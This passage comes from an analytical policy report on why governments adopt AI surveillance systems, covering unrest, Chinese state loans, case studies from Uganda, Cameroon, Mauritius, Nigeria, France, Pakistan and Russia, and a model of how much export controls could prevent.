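Another problem is that the study's measure of unrest includes some of the government's own repression. GDELT sorts events into 20 broad types, and Beraja and colleagues count 12 of them as unrest, including protests and fights but also sanctions, investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval. Two of their three sample headlines are about arrests, of activists in Laos and of monks in Tibet. A government that decides to crack down may arrest activists and order cameras in the same year, so measured unrest and camera purchases would rise together even if no protest had prompted the order.

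Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections, which fits this explanation. They suggest that both may result from a government's move towards tighter political control, and do not claim that the imports caused the decline. But in an earlier paper on Africa, Carter and Carter found no sign that online surveillance or arrests for political posts increased in the year before a Huawei project. This is some evidence that a crackdown was not already under way, although a government could begin one in the year it buys.

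Press attention could also create a false link between unrest and purchases, because the data on both come from published reports. If journalists write more about a country in a particular year, researchers may find more of both. GDELT counts an event once however many outlets report it, but more journalists would still find more events. Press attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should affect the data for mature democracies too, and the estimate for them is negative.

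The timing is also hard to interpret. The data are annual, so they can't show whether a deal came before or after a protest in the same year. Beraja and colleagues report no upward trend in imports before the unrest, but this check relies on a single coefficient, for deals two years before the unrest (−0.025, standard error 0.021), because the previous year is the baseline.

The whole increase comes in the year of the unrest, which is also surprising. A government starting from nothing would need to choose a system, arrange finance and negotiate a contract, which often takes more than a few months, so we would expect many deals to come one or two years later. In the basic model, however, the chance of a deal is 2.4 points lower one year after the unrest (standard error 1.3) and almost unchanged after two years. This suggests that some governments sign or announce deals they were already discussing.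 Unrest may also bring some purchases forward, which would explain the dip in the following year, but the dip is too uncertain to rely on and shrinks to 1.6 points with full controls.

### Coups and crime

Carter and Carter found no link between coup attempts in a country and the value of Huawei's commitments to it in the following year. This result is compatible with the findings on unrest, although Carter and Carter contrast the two. Beraja and colleagues also found no increase in the year after unrest, and Carter and Carter did not use country fixed effects, so they mostly compared unstable countries with stable ones. Coup attempts are also rare, which makes any effect hard to detect.

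Street cameras help the police find protest leaders, but they are less useful against army officers plotting a coup in a barracks. Carter and Carter note that coups have also become less important to autocrats. By their figures, coups and assassinations caused 70 per cent of autocrats' exits from power between 1960 and 1989, but 25 per cent between 1990 and 2021. Elections, term limits and popular pressure accounted for 68 per cent in the later period. An autocrat who buys surveillance technology to stay in power is probably more worried about protests than about coups.

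The timing of Huawei's African projects also suggests causes outside the buying countries. Carter and Carter report that 2009 and 2010 accounted for about 35 per cent of Huawei's transfers to sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2017, and that 2014 and 2015 accounted for another 36 per cent. The first wave followed the global financial crisis, when China was looking for foreign demand for its goods. The second followed the extension to Africa of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Because about 71 per cent of the transfers fell in these four years, local crises can't be the main reason for their timing.

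Crime is a more persistent problem than a protest or a coup, so it may help explain which countries buy surveillance systems but is less useful for explaining when they buy them. The main evidence comes from *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020). Greitens's team searched company, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese for Chinese policing platforms. A platform had to combine data from sources such as cameras and criminal records and feed it to a command centre, so a city that had only bought Hikvision cameras did not count. They found such platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019.

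Greitens reports that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt these platforms, as were countries of strategic importance to China, and that the level of democracy had little to do with adoption. But the paper gives no table or coefficient for the crime finding, and a note refers readers to a book manuscript in progress. *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, a description of her follow-up project, repeats the finding without figures. The finding is plausible, but other researchers can't yet check it, or tell how strong the relationship is and whether it would remain after accounting for poverty, urbanisation and region.

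Crime probably influences these purchases. Greitens points out that the officials who choose these systems are often mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety. They have to show results on crime, sometimes before the next election. China's closed, ready-made systems are quicker to set up than the open systems that the United States prefers, which gives them an advantage with a mayor who needs results soon. An export control that delayed a Western supplier by several months could increase that advantage.

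However, an official's stated reason for buying may come partly from the seller. Huawei tailors its marketing to the region, stressing crime to Latin American buyers, extremist threats to Middle Eastern buyers, and the environment and data management to Europeans. Officials can also believe, with little evidence, that a system will reduce crime. Greitens found almost no rigorous research on whether Chinese platforms work outside China.

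In the Philippines, a camera surveillance project was meant to address a long-standing concern about crime, but the date of the agreement came from an unrelated diplomatic visit. The Philippines and China signed it during Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, as one of 29 agreements. It was for a system of 12,000 cameras, with Huawei as a partner and a Chinese loan covering most of the cost of nearly $400 million. The agreement set targets of cutting crime by 15 per cent and improving police response times by 25 per cent.

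### From crisis to contract in Uganda and Cameroon

We can test whether a crisis created the demand for a system by looking for an earlier plan, such as a pilot project, a tender or a new law. Even if a plan existed, the crisis may have led the government to buy sooner or buy more.

In March 2017, gunmen in Kampala killed Andrew Felix Kaweesi, a senior Ugandan police commander, and President Museveni called for cameras in towns and along highways. In 2019, according to Carter and Carter, the security forces contracted with Huawei for a $126 million facial recognition system. Judging only by these dates, the killing appears to have prompted the purchase.

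But Uganda had been expanding its surveillance for years before the killing. A 2010 law let the government monitor private communications, and in 2015 Museveni received Kampala's first 20 Huawei cameras. That project cost just under $1.2 million, and its stated purpose was to "track illegal activity". So the killing did not create the demand for Chinese surveillance cameras, but it may well have increased it, since the later system cost more than a hundred times as much.

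Even the increase has more than one possible explanation. The security services were already tracking Bobi Wine by 2018, and he became Museveni's main opponent in the 2021 election. A government worried about Wine would have had reason to expand the system even if Kaweesi had not been murdered. An event study would not settle the question, because the contract came two years after the killing, and the average effect after two years is close to zero.

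In Cameroon, the contract came much sooner. Protests in the country's English-speaking regions began in late 2016 and grew into the Anglophone Crisis. In February 2017, the government announced a contract with Huawei on the front page of its newspaper, the *Cameroon Tribune*. Carter and Carter report that it provided for 1,500 cameras in regional capitals and other strategic places, 2,000 portable listening devices with cameras, and nine command centres.

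The unrest and the Chinese deal came close together, which is the pattern Beraja and colleagues found. But a few months is very little time to design a national system, and the plan extended beyond the regions where people were protesting. Cameroon was also already the largest recipient of Huawei projects in Africa. The government probably had at least part of the plan ready, although the published details don't prove it. It may also have timed the announcement to warn protesters. If so, a dataset that dates purchases by news reports would link the purchase to the unrest even if negotiations had started much earlier.

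Beraja and colleagues looked for deals no more than two years after unrest, so their event study would also miss slower responses. A possible example is the network of 6,000 facial recognition cameras in Egypt's new capital. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, reports that observers see the network as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the 2011 protests that overthrew President Hosni Mubarak.

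### France's Olympic trial and its extensions

The 2024 Paris Olympics, a planned event with a known terrorism risk, prompted France to authorise a temporary trial of algorithmic video in a law of 19 May 2023. The software could search camera footage for set events, such as a sudden crowd movement or an abandoned bag, but the law did not allow it to recognise faces. The law changed what the authorities could do with cameras, many of which were already in place.

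La Quadrature du Net (2023), a French digital rights group that challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, pointed out that the technology had existed for many years. In a debate on the 2030 Winter Olympics, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), a politician who opposed the trial alleged that towns had already acquired algorithmic video systems in breach of the law. The allegation fits the group's account of an established technology.

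The threat to the Games was real. An Assemblée nationale paper on security at the Olympics records sabotage when the Olympic flame arrived in Marseille and on several high-speed railway lines the night before the opening ceremony. But the trial's supporters looked for other laws through which to extend it, rather than letting it end soon after the Games, which suggests it was not only a response to them.

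They first added an extension to a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council ruled that this provision had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025). Another extension then appeared in the bill for the 2030 Winter Games. A member of the Assemblée nationale committee examining that bill acknowledged that the extended trial would end before the Games. He said he supported it because there had been too little time to test the software properly in 2024. That is a reasonable argument for a longer trial with or without the Winter Games.

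In 2026, the government proposed an amendment at the Assemblée nationale to a general public order bill, known as RIPOST, to extend the trial from 31 December 2027 to 31 December 2030. It said that the original purposes would stay strictly the same. The amendment would also allow the software to be used at places at risk from exceptional circumstances, for renewable periods of up to three months. Opposition deputies, including Amirshahi and Arrighi, wanted to keep the 2027 end date and argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked.

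Parliament passed the bill, and the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of it that summer. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video among the law's main measures. The Olympics therefore gave the government an occasion to legalise a technology that was already available, and demand for it continued after the Games.

France may adopt live facial recognition in the same way. Toulouse has tested algorithmic video software, and *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) quotes a speaker who discussed using a photograph to find a person on live street cameras in a terrorist case or other extreme situation. The speaker said the technology was ready and the law was the remaining obstacle. EU rules also restrict live facial recognition. If an attack led France to relax its own law as far as those rules allow, the police could start using software that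 suppliers had already developed and cities had already tried.

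## What loans, prices and supplier packages add

Even a government that badly wants a national camera network may be unable to pay for it from one year's budget. Chinese state banks lend many poorer governments the money, usually on condition that they buy from Chinese firms. These tied loans clearly affect who supplies the equipment, but it is much less certain that they lead governments to buy systems they would otherwise have done without.

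*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, is the largest recent collection of spending figures and covers 11 African countries. Chinese companies supplied all 11, as Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on smart city surveillance from these companies, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Ozibo (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, gives the total as at least $2.1 billion and names Nigeria as the largest spender.

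Researchers describe a typical package in Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). A government borrows, say, $250 million from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (Eximbank) and has to spend it on Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. *China’s Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes Chinese state-bank finance as requiring Chinese suppliers. Guinea, one of the newest borrowers, obtained an Eximbank loan in March 2026 for surveillance at 324 sites in eight cities, according to Shinn's *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (2026). ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, puts the deal at $56 million.

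### Nigeria's loan in figures

TechAfrica News (2026) traces Nigeria's $470 million to the National Public Security Communication System, which is much older than the IDS report. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit for Nigeria National Public Security* sets out the terms. Nigeria signed a $470 million contract with ZTE in August 2010. Four months later, China Eximbank agreed to lend 85 per cent of the price, or $399.5 million, over 20 years at a fixed interest rate of 2.5 per cent. Nigeria had to fund the other $70.5 million.

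For the first seven years, the grace period, Nigeria owed only interest, which on the full loan comes to about $10 million a year. It then had 13 years to repay the principal:

399.5 ÷ 13 = $30.7 million a year.

By the end of 2020, Nigeria had repaid three years' worth of principal ($92.2 million) and $89.0 million in interest, and it still owed $307.3 million. On the same schedule, it will pay roughly another $40 million in interest by 2030, bringing the total cost of the $470 million system to about $600 million.

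The loan is still cheap. Economists measure how cheap with the grant element, the share of a loan that is in effect a gift:

grant element = (loan − present value of repayments) ÷ loan.

The present value is what the future repayments are worth on the day of signing, discounted for each year's delay. AidData puts Nigeria's grant element at 52 per cent, which matches a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. At that rate, the deposit and repayments together were worth about $261 million in 2010, or 45 per cent less than the contract price. At a 5 per cent rate, the saving falls to about 20 per cent. A rival without cheap credit to offer would have had to undercut ZTE by 20 to 45 per cent to match the deal.

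Nigeria borrowed cheaply for its camera network, but AidData reports that the network lay idle for many years because it cost so much to administer and maintain. Vandals also damaged it, and motorists knocked down cameras. In 2018, shortly after the first repayment of principal fell due, the government announced plans to revive it. Nigeria was therefore paying for a system it was not using, which hardly counts as adoption.

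Nigeria's project may not have been an AI system either. TechAfrica News says the country's spending included AI-powered facial recognition and number plate recognition, but AidData's detailed description of the project mentions neither. It lists a police radio network with capacity for 1.5 million lines, about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos, video conferencing, police databases and emergency phone numbers. The police may have added recognition software later, but the largest national figure in the IDS report seems to come mostly from a 2010 contract for police communications.

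### Who moved first in Mauritius

The IDS figure for Mauritius, $456 million, equals the sum of two 20-year leases in AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*, one of $410 million for cameras and a command centre and one of $46 million for police radios. Much of this money is not due until the 2030s, so Mauritius cannot have spent it yet. Nigeria and Mauritius together make up about 44 per cent of the IDS total of $2.1 billion. The total is therefore a fair indication of how much these governments have committed to pay, but a poor measure of recent spending on AI.

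Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, borrowed $73.7 million for the surveillance system it leases to the police. The government guaranteed the loan, which runs for 20 years at 2 per cent interest, with a seven-year grace period. The police paid $13 million in advance and owe an annual fee for the cameras and command centre of $16.6 million for seven years and $21.6 million for the next 13. This $5 million increase comes at about the time the company must start repaying principal, at roughly $5.7 million a year, so the lease probably passes the repayments on to the police.

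The loan comes to only 16 per cent of the total lease cost of $465.3 million, which includes $9.3 million for steel poles. Nobody outside the project can say exactly what the rest pays for, because the police withheld the contracts even from the national auditor. Some of it presumably covers maintenance, staff and the telecom company's profit. These running costs may matter more than the loan to a government deciding whether it can afford a safe city.

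Feldstein's account that Mauritius took Chinese finance and then turned to Huawei also looks doubtful, given the dates. Kasenally found in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* that officials had been discussing an upgrade to the police's existing cameras when Huawei made an unsolicited bid in 2015. The upgrade grew into a plan for 4,000 smart cameras. Huawei signed its contract in December 2017, and Eximbank's loan followed in April 2018. The government avoided competitive bidding by invoking a national security exemption. The loan agreement is secret, but Kasenally infers from usual Chinese practice that it required Chinese contractors.

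In both countries, the supplier had a contract before the bank signed the loan. The loan may still have mattered, because a government may sign a contract only after the bank has informally promised to lend. But the order of events suggests that in Mauritius, Huawei's proposal did more than the loan to enlarge the project. Mauritius would probably have bought some cameras anyway, and Huawei's offer, with finance available, turned a modest purchase into a national system.

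### Chinese aid in the cross-country data

The IDS report cannot show how common this is, because it covers only countries that bought. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, attributes the spread to both Chinese policy and African demand, but does not estimate how much each contributes. Two statistical studies come closer to a test, and they seem to disagree:

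| | Carter and Carter | Beraja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Value of Huawei's commitments to a country each year | Whether a country buys any surveillance AI from China |
| Deals covered | 153 Huawei projects with Chinese state support, mostly in communications | Surveillance AI deals, however the buyer paid |
| Period | 2000–2017 | 2008–2021 |
| Measure of finance | Chinese aid in the same year | Total Chinese aid |
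| Result | More aid, larger commitments | No clear link |

Huawei makes larger commitments to populous and poorer countries, which Carter and Carter attribute to demand. They argue that populous countries are attractive markets and that poorer ones are drawn to low prices.

But their aid result may partly reflect how the data were compiled, because AidData's Huawei projects all have Chinese state support. Carter and Carter (2024), in *Online Appendix*, also take figures for Chinese development aid from AidData, and the aid measure in this regression probably comes from there too. If so, a subsidised loan for a Huawei network could raise both a country's aid total and its Huawei total. The link with poverty has a similar weakness, since China lends mostly to low- and middle-income countries.

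Beraja and colleagues added Chinese aid to their regression on Chinese exports. They wanted to know whether aid explained why autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI from China, and it did not: the estimate for regime type barely moved, from 0.222 to 0.218. The coefficient on aid was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.049. So a country with one standard deviation more Chinese aid was 0.4 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other advanced Chinese goods. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

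0.4 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about −9 to +10 percentage points.

These data are consistent with an effect of several points in either direction. The estimate is imprecise partly because each country supplies only one observation for surveillance AI, however many other products the regression includes.

Total aid is also a poor stand-in for a loan tied to one project. A $3 billion railway loan would count about 40 times as much as the Mauritian safe city loan, although it would pay for no cameras. This kind of error usually pushes an estimate towards zero, so a real effect of surveillance loans could easily go undetected.

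Beraja and colleagues tried three narrower measures in their appendix and describe the results as similar. The estimate is 4.7 points (standard error 4.5) for official development assistance, the most generous kind, and −1.2 points (5.0) for other official flows. For direct finance, it is 3.6 points (2.1), with a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 7.7. One borderline result out of four is weak evidence that finance makes a purchase more likely.

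The two studies' results are compatible, because loans could enlarge purchases without greatly changing the number of countries that buy from China. If a government would buy 500 cameras from Huawei without a loan and 2,000 with one, the loan would raise the value of Huawei's projects, as Carter and Carter found, but Beraja and colleagues would record one buying country in either case. Neither study tests whether loans change the number of countries that buy from any supplier, Chinese or not.

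### Why Chinese firms sell to so many countries

China's success as an exporter does not depend only on loans. The 47-point export advantage that Beraja and colleagues found is a gap between China and other exporters. For a typical exporter, a sale of surveillance AI to a given country is 35.6 percentage points less likely than a sale of another advanced product. For China, the corresponding figure is

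−35.6 + 47.4 = +11.8 points.

In other advanced goods, China does about as well as any exporter of its size and location.

The 47-point figure exaggerates China's lead over its real competitors because most of the "other exporters" in the comparison sold no surveillance AI. Only 36 countries exported any. When Beraja and colleagues compare China with the United States alone, the lead falls to 17.2 points (standard error 4.3). That is still substantial, and it better reflects the choice a government faces between actual bidders.

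Beraja and colleagues trace the advantage largely to China's home market. Chinese police forces buy a lot of facial recognition, often because local officials want to suppress unrest. A firm that wins a police contract gets government data, such as street camera footage, and trains its algorithms on it. It can then use the improved software in other products, including exports. In earlier work, they found that firms that won such contracts developed more new products and became more likely to export. The Chinese government also gives AI firms subsidies and tax incentives, and helps them train and recruit staff.

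The evidence on police contracts is good, but Beraja and colleagues do not divide the 47 points between procurement, data and subsidies. They also say their data cannot show whether China subsidises exports to autocracies in particular. If much of the advantage comes from the home market, Chinese firms would remain strong competitors even without state bank loans for surveillance abroad.

### What the prices show

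Carter and Carter report that Huawei's telecommunications equipment is up to 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies and favourable Eximbank loans. Nobody has published a comparable figure for safe city systems.

The median contract value is $22.5 million for Chinese sellers and $21.5 million for others, but these figures don't show whether Chinese systems are cheaper. A contract's value is the price multiplied by the quantity, and Beraja and colleagues have no data on quantities. If Chinese equipment were 30 per cent cheaper, $22.5 million would buy what costs about $32 million elsewhere, so the medians could be similar despite a large difference in price. The medians also come from only about 80 contracts.

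Contract prices are hard to compare, even per camera. The Mauritian lease works out at roughly $100,000 per camera and the 12,000-camera Philippine project at about $33,000, but the Mauritian figure includes 20 years of service and a command centre. A fair comparison would need rival bids for the same specification, including maintenance and credit, and direct deals like the Mauritian one don't produce them.

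### Training and strategic ties

Suppliers and the Chinese government offer training and technical help as well as equipment and credit. ADF Magazine describes packages that combine this help with loans. In Carter and Carter's data, education is the second most common type of Huawei project, and many of these projects are government training programmes that accompany equipment. They make up only 0.01 per cent of the recorded value. A course for police officers costs far less than a camera network, so dollar totals barely reflect this kind of support.

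Training matters because many governments struggle to operate what they buy. Carter and Carter suggest this may be why Huawei also supplies its own staff. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped the security forces intercept journalists' encrypted messages and track their locations. Such help makes a system more useful and gives the buyer a reason to return to the same firm for upgrades.

It is harder to say whether training leads to the first purchase. Officers who visit a Chinese command centre may come home wanting one. But a government that has already chosen Huawei will also send its officers for training, and a government growing closer to China may seek training, loans and cameras at the same time. Mauritius Telecom took part in early discussions of the safe city in 2015 and joined a related delegation to China. These contacts could have created demand or simply prepared for a purchase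 that senior politicians had already decided to make.

Mauritius was also in a dispute with Britain over the Chagos Islands, which include the American base at Diego Garcia. Kasenally suggests that this quarrel with its traditional partners made it a good time for Mauritius to move closer to China. Her explanation fits Greitens's 2020 finding that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt Chinese policing platforms. Strategic ties can therefore make both loans and purchases more common, so the two would be correlated even if the loans did not lead to the purchases.

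### Would the government have bought anyway?

The effect of a loan depends on what the government would have done without it. It might have bought nothing, a smaller system, or a similar one from someone else. Stopping a loan therefore reduces adoption only if the government doesn't find another way to pay or another supplier.

The most direct evidence would come from loans that fell through. Shinn cites a count of at least 26 African countries with Chinese safe city systems that are operating, planned or stalled. Researchers could compare projects that stalled because Eximbank refused or withdrew credit with similar projects that went ahead. The loan was probably decisive if the refused governments had no working system five years later, but not if most had bought one from a Chinese firm with their own money, or from a French or Israeli firm. The comparison would only work if the refusals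 had a cause unrelated to the governments' interest in surveillance, such as a general cut in Eximbank's lending, because a bank may also turn down governments that were never serious about buying.

The same approach could work with many countries at once. Carter and Carter's two waves of Huawei projects in Africa followed changes in Chinese policy, which gives researchers a source of variation that did not begin with the buyers. They could check whether countries with long-standing links to Eximbank acquired more systems in those years than countries without them. They would have to count systems from every supplier, including domestic ones:

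extra adoption = extra Chinese systems − purchases lost by other suppliers.

If a wave of loans leads to ten more Chinese systems while other suppliers sell seven fewer than they otherwise would, the loans have created three new adopters and moved seven purchases from other suppliers to Chinese ones. A researcher with data only on Chinese projects would count all ten as new adoption caused by the loans.

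In individual cases, researchers can look for a plan that predates the loan, as they would after a crisis. A budget line for cameras or a rival's offer from before the loan would be good evidence of one. The size of the plan also matters. In Mauritius, the fair comparison is between the modest upgrade discussed before 2015 and the 4,000-camera system the government ordered.

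## How much of the market a supply control can reach

A supply-side control prevents a purchase only if it covers the seller, stops the sale and leaves the buyer without another supplier. A simple model combines these conditions:

share of purchases prevented = c × b × (1 − r).

Here c is coverage, the share of supply that comes from sellers under the control. The blocking rate, b, is the share of those sellers' sales that the control actually stops. The replacement rate, r, is the share of blocked buyers who get a similar system elsewhere. Suppose governments want to buy 100 systems. The control covers 40 of them and stops 30, and 24 of the 30 blocked buyers find another supplier. The control then prevents six purchases:

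0.40 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

Because the terms multiply, a control that is very weak in one respect achieves little, however strong it is in the others.

Trade data give a rough figure for c. Customs records and companies' statements about their customers give some evidence on b. To measure r, researchers would have to follow blocked buyers for several years and check what they bought instead. So far, the evidence on r comes from individual cases.

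### What different bans could prevent

Beraja and colleagues recorded an average of 8.5 surveillance AI deals per autocracy or weak democracy, of which 2.2 came from China and 0.8 from the United States. The table assumes that each ban works perfectly, so b is 1:

| Who stops selling | Share of deals covered | Share prevented if four in five blocked buyers find a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| American firms | 9% | 2% |
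| Chinese firms | 26% | 5% |
| All exporters except China | 74% | 15% |

Even if no buyer found a replacement, a perfect American ban would prevent only 9 per cent of these deals. About 65 per cent came from neither China nor the United States. Germany, for example, was the second-largest exporter of smart city systems, with 124 deals compared with China's 158. Among smart city deals in autocracies and weak democracies, the American share falls to 6 per cent, and the combined share of all exporters except China rises to 78 per cent.

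The replacement rate of four in five is an illustration, and the true rate probably varies from ban to ban. A government that loses an American supplier can still turn to firms in China, Germany, Japan or Israel. If every country except China stopped selling, it could turn only to Chinese or domestic firms, and some governments would not want to depend on China. If half the blocked buyers found a replacement, this broad ban would prevent 37 per cent of deals instead of 15. But dozens of governments would have to enforce it, and some would do so badly. If they stopped only half the sales it covered, it would prevent about 19 per cent of deals.

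The shares are also uncertain because the trade data leave out the size of deals, include some deals between businesses, and don't cover any change in suppliers' market shares after 2021.

The averages don't match the paper's totals either. Multiplied by the number of countries, they come to about 1,320 deals, but Beraja and colleagues report 1,488 for the same hundred economies. For American exports, the averages give about 51 fewer deals than the reported total. Even if all 51 went to autocracies and weak democracies, and no other deals were missing there, the American share would rise only to about 19 per cent, so American firms would still be a minority supplier.

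Preventing 9 per cent of purchases would reduce the number of governments with AI surveillance by much less than 9 per cent. The average country in this group would lose fewer than one of its 8.5 deals and would still have a system from another supplier. A foreign export ban also cannot stop governments from buying from domestic companies, and the trade data omit those purchases.

Controls on components may reach further than these shares suggest. Sales in the trade data are recorded by the seller's nationality, but a Chinese or Russian system may run on American chips, so an American chip control could also affect sales by Chinese or Russian firms.

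### How Pakistan replaced a Canadian supplier

Pakistan switched from a Canadian supplier of internet monitoring equipment to a Chinese one in 2023, apparently with little delay. Its Web Monitoring System inspects internet traffic and blocks websites. Nukta quotes the chairman of Pakistan's telecommunications regulator as saying that the system dated from 2006 and had received four upgrades, most recently in 2023. Feldstein classes such equipment separately from AI surveillance, so the case is evidence about replacing suppliers in a related market.

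Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces a 2018 version of the country's internet firewall to Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there, and the Chinese company Geedge Networks quickly took its place, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). The United States blacklisted Sandvine only in February 2024, so the listing can't have caused the withdrawal. The case is still evidence of how easily a buyer can replace a supplier.

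When Sandvine left, Pakistan did not have to start again, because it kept the company's hardware and a local contractor that had dealt with it. Amnesty International's *Shadows of control* reports that an early version of the new firewall reused Sandvine equipment and that the contractor, A Hamson, helped to install and maintain it. Trade records in Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025) list A Hamson among the firms that had received Sandvine's shipments.

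The new equipment came from several countries. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation delivered hardware to another Pakistani company, and the Chinese firm New H3C supplied server components. Amnesty International also found products from the American company Niagara Networks and software licences from France's Thales. Sandvine's departure did not affect Pakistan's separate system for intercepting phone calls and messages, which mostly uses technology from the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion.

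The published dates allow only a rough estimate of the delay. In July 2024, a minister confirmed that the government was putting a firewall in place (VOA, *Pakistani minister confirms internet firewall, rejects censorship concerns*, 2024). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, cites local media reports that the authorities installed it at the landing stations of undersea cables in August. If Sandvine left at the start of 2023, the gap was at most 20 months, and some filtering may have continued throughout. Sandvine's withdrawal may not have caused the delay, since Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, notes that a lack of money had held up the project after its approval in 2019.

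There is no good figure for what the change of supplier cost. An opinion article in The Financial Daily puts the whole firewall project at about 40 billion rupees, or roughly $145 million at late-2026 exchange rates, but we don't know what Sandvine would have charged for a similar upgrade. A Pakistani software industry association warned that internet disruption in 2024 could cost the economy $300 million, according to ABC News' *Pakistan suffers internet slowdown as government denies setting up a national firewall*. But the government denied that the firewall was responsible, and other experts blamed faults in undersea cables and the use of VPNs, which hide what a user is doing online.

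Pakistan seems to have got a more capable system. Amnesty International describes the Geedge version as an improvement and says it can block VPNs. It is less clear how well the system works in practice. The Financial Daily article calls the project a failure and cites reports that the government had dismantled it. The News reported that officials denied this in February 2026 and told a parliamentary committee that the system was "fully operational". The IT minister told senators on 1 December 2026 that the firewall and the Web Monitoring System were protecting the country's networks, according to Daily Imroz's *IT minister briefs Senate panel on cyber safeguards and connectivity* (2026).

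Pakistan may not be typical of the several dozen countries that Sandvine left. We know that Geedge replaced Sandvine in Pakistan because more than 100,000 of Geedge's documents leaked. A government that lost Sandvine and found no other supplier would not appear in those files. Geedge's growth also doesn't depend only on Western withdrawals. The Globe and Mail reports that it supplied clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology they had not had before. Researchers could estimate r directly by checking every country Sandvine left and measuring the share that had a similar system a few years later.

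### Counting delay and higher prices

A control that only delays a purchase still reduces surveillance for a time, but the basic model gives it no credit for this. Instead of purchases, we can count system-years, meaning the number of systems in use multiplied by the years they operate. If buyers who find a replacement wait d years for it, the share of system-years lost over a period of H years is

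c × b × [(1 − r) + r × d/H].

Suppose again that four in five blocked buyers find a replacement, that each waits one year, and that we look at the first five years. The term in square brackets is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36.

A perfect American ban would prevent 2 per cent of purchases and remove about 3 per cent of system-years in that period. A ban by every exporter except China would remove about 27 per cent of system-years. The one-year delay is an assumption, and it matters less over a longer period. But a year without cameras could matter a great deal to an opposition party if it included an election.

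Higher prices can also reduce the size of a system. If cameras cost 25 per cent more, a government with a fixed budget can afford 20 per cent fewer of them. Neither Feldstein's index nor the trade dataset would show this reduction.

### Facial recognition in Russia under sanctions

Facial recognition spread quickly in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, despite export controls and sanctions, mainly because most of the software was domestic. Moscow's system runs on algorithms from three Russian companies and one Belarusian company, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. A Western ban on selling finished facial recognition systems to Moscow would therefore have covered almost none of its supply. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned one of the Russian companies, NtechLab, but the Russian authorities can still buy from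 it.

Western governments had more influence over the chips. Reuters found that at least three of the four companies had used chips from Nvidia or Intel with their algorithms. NtechLab and VisionLabs used Nvidia's to compare one face quickly with many others, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Nvidia announced on 5 March 2022 that it was stopping all sales in Russia, and it closed its offices there that October, as Vice reported. Yet Reuters found Russian customs records of imports continuing through October. Reuters does not suggest that either company broke the rules, so resellers probably account for at least some of these shipments. The records show that b was below 1 for more than seven months, but we can't tell how far below without knowing how many chips Russian buyers wanted.

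NtechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that its system worked in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, according to VSquare, an investigative journalism site. Two months earlier, the head of the state-owned company Rostec had said the cameras covered about 40 cities. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and both men had reason to exaggerate. Other evidence confirms that the technology remained in use. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) reports that police detained at least 19 people whom Moscow's surveillance systems had identified after memorial gatherings for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in February 2024. The Moscow Times (2025) reported in July that NtechLab would soon begin introducing its technology at airports.

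The controls may have had some effect despite this growth. Facial recognition might have spread even faster with unlimited access to Nvidia chips, and the war probably increased the government's demand for surveillance. There is no similar country without sanctions to compare Russia with, and no published estimate of how much the controls raised prices, slowed installation or reduced accuracy.

Money may have mattered more than sanctions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, equipping a large Russian city cost an estimated 100 to 110 million roubles, then about $1.3 million to $1.4 million. Experts thought this was too much for regional governments, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab face biometrics piloted in ten more Russian cities’ public security systems*. VSquare's analysis of leaked Kremlin documents found that the Russian administration was paying for a national system. If the controls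 had doubled the pandemic-era price, equipping a city would still have cost less than $3 million, which could have stopped a poor region acting alone but would probably not have stopped the central government.

Russian companies can also replace Western ones abroad. In the four months after the invasion, NtechLab announced a partnership with a Bangladeshi software company, delivered a facial recognition system to Sri Lanka and announced an expansion in Mexico, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A Western export ban would therefore leave some governments with Russian as well as Chinese alternatives.

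### Which goods are hard to replace

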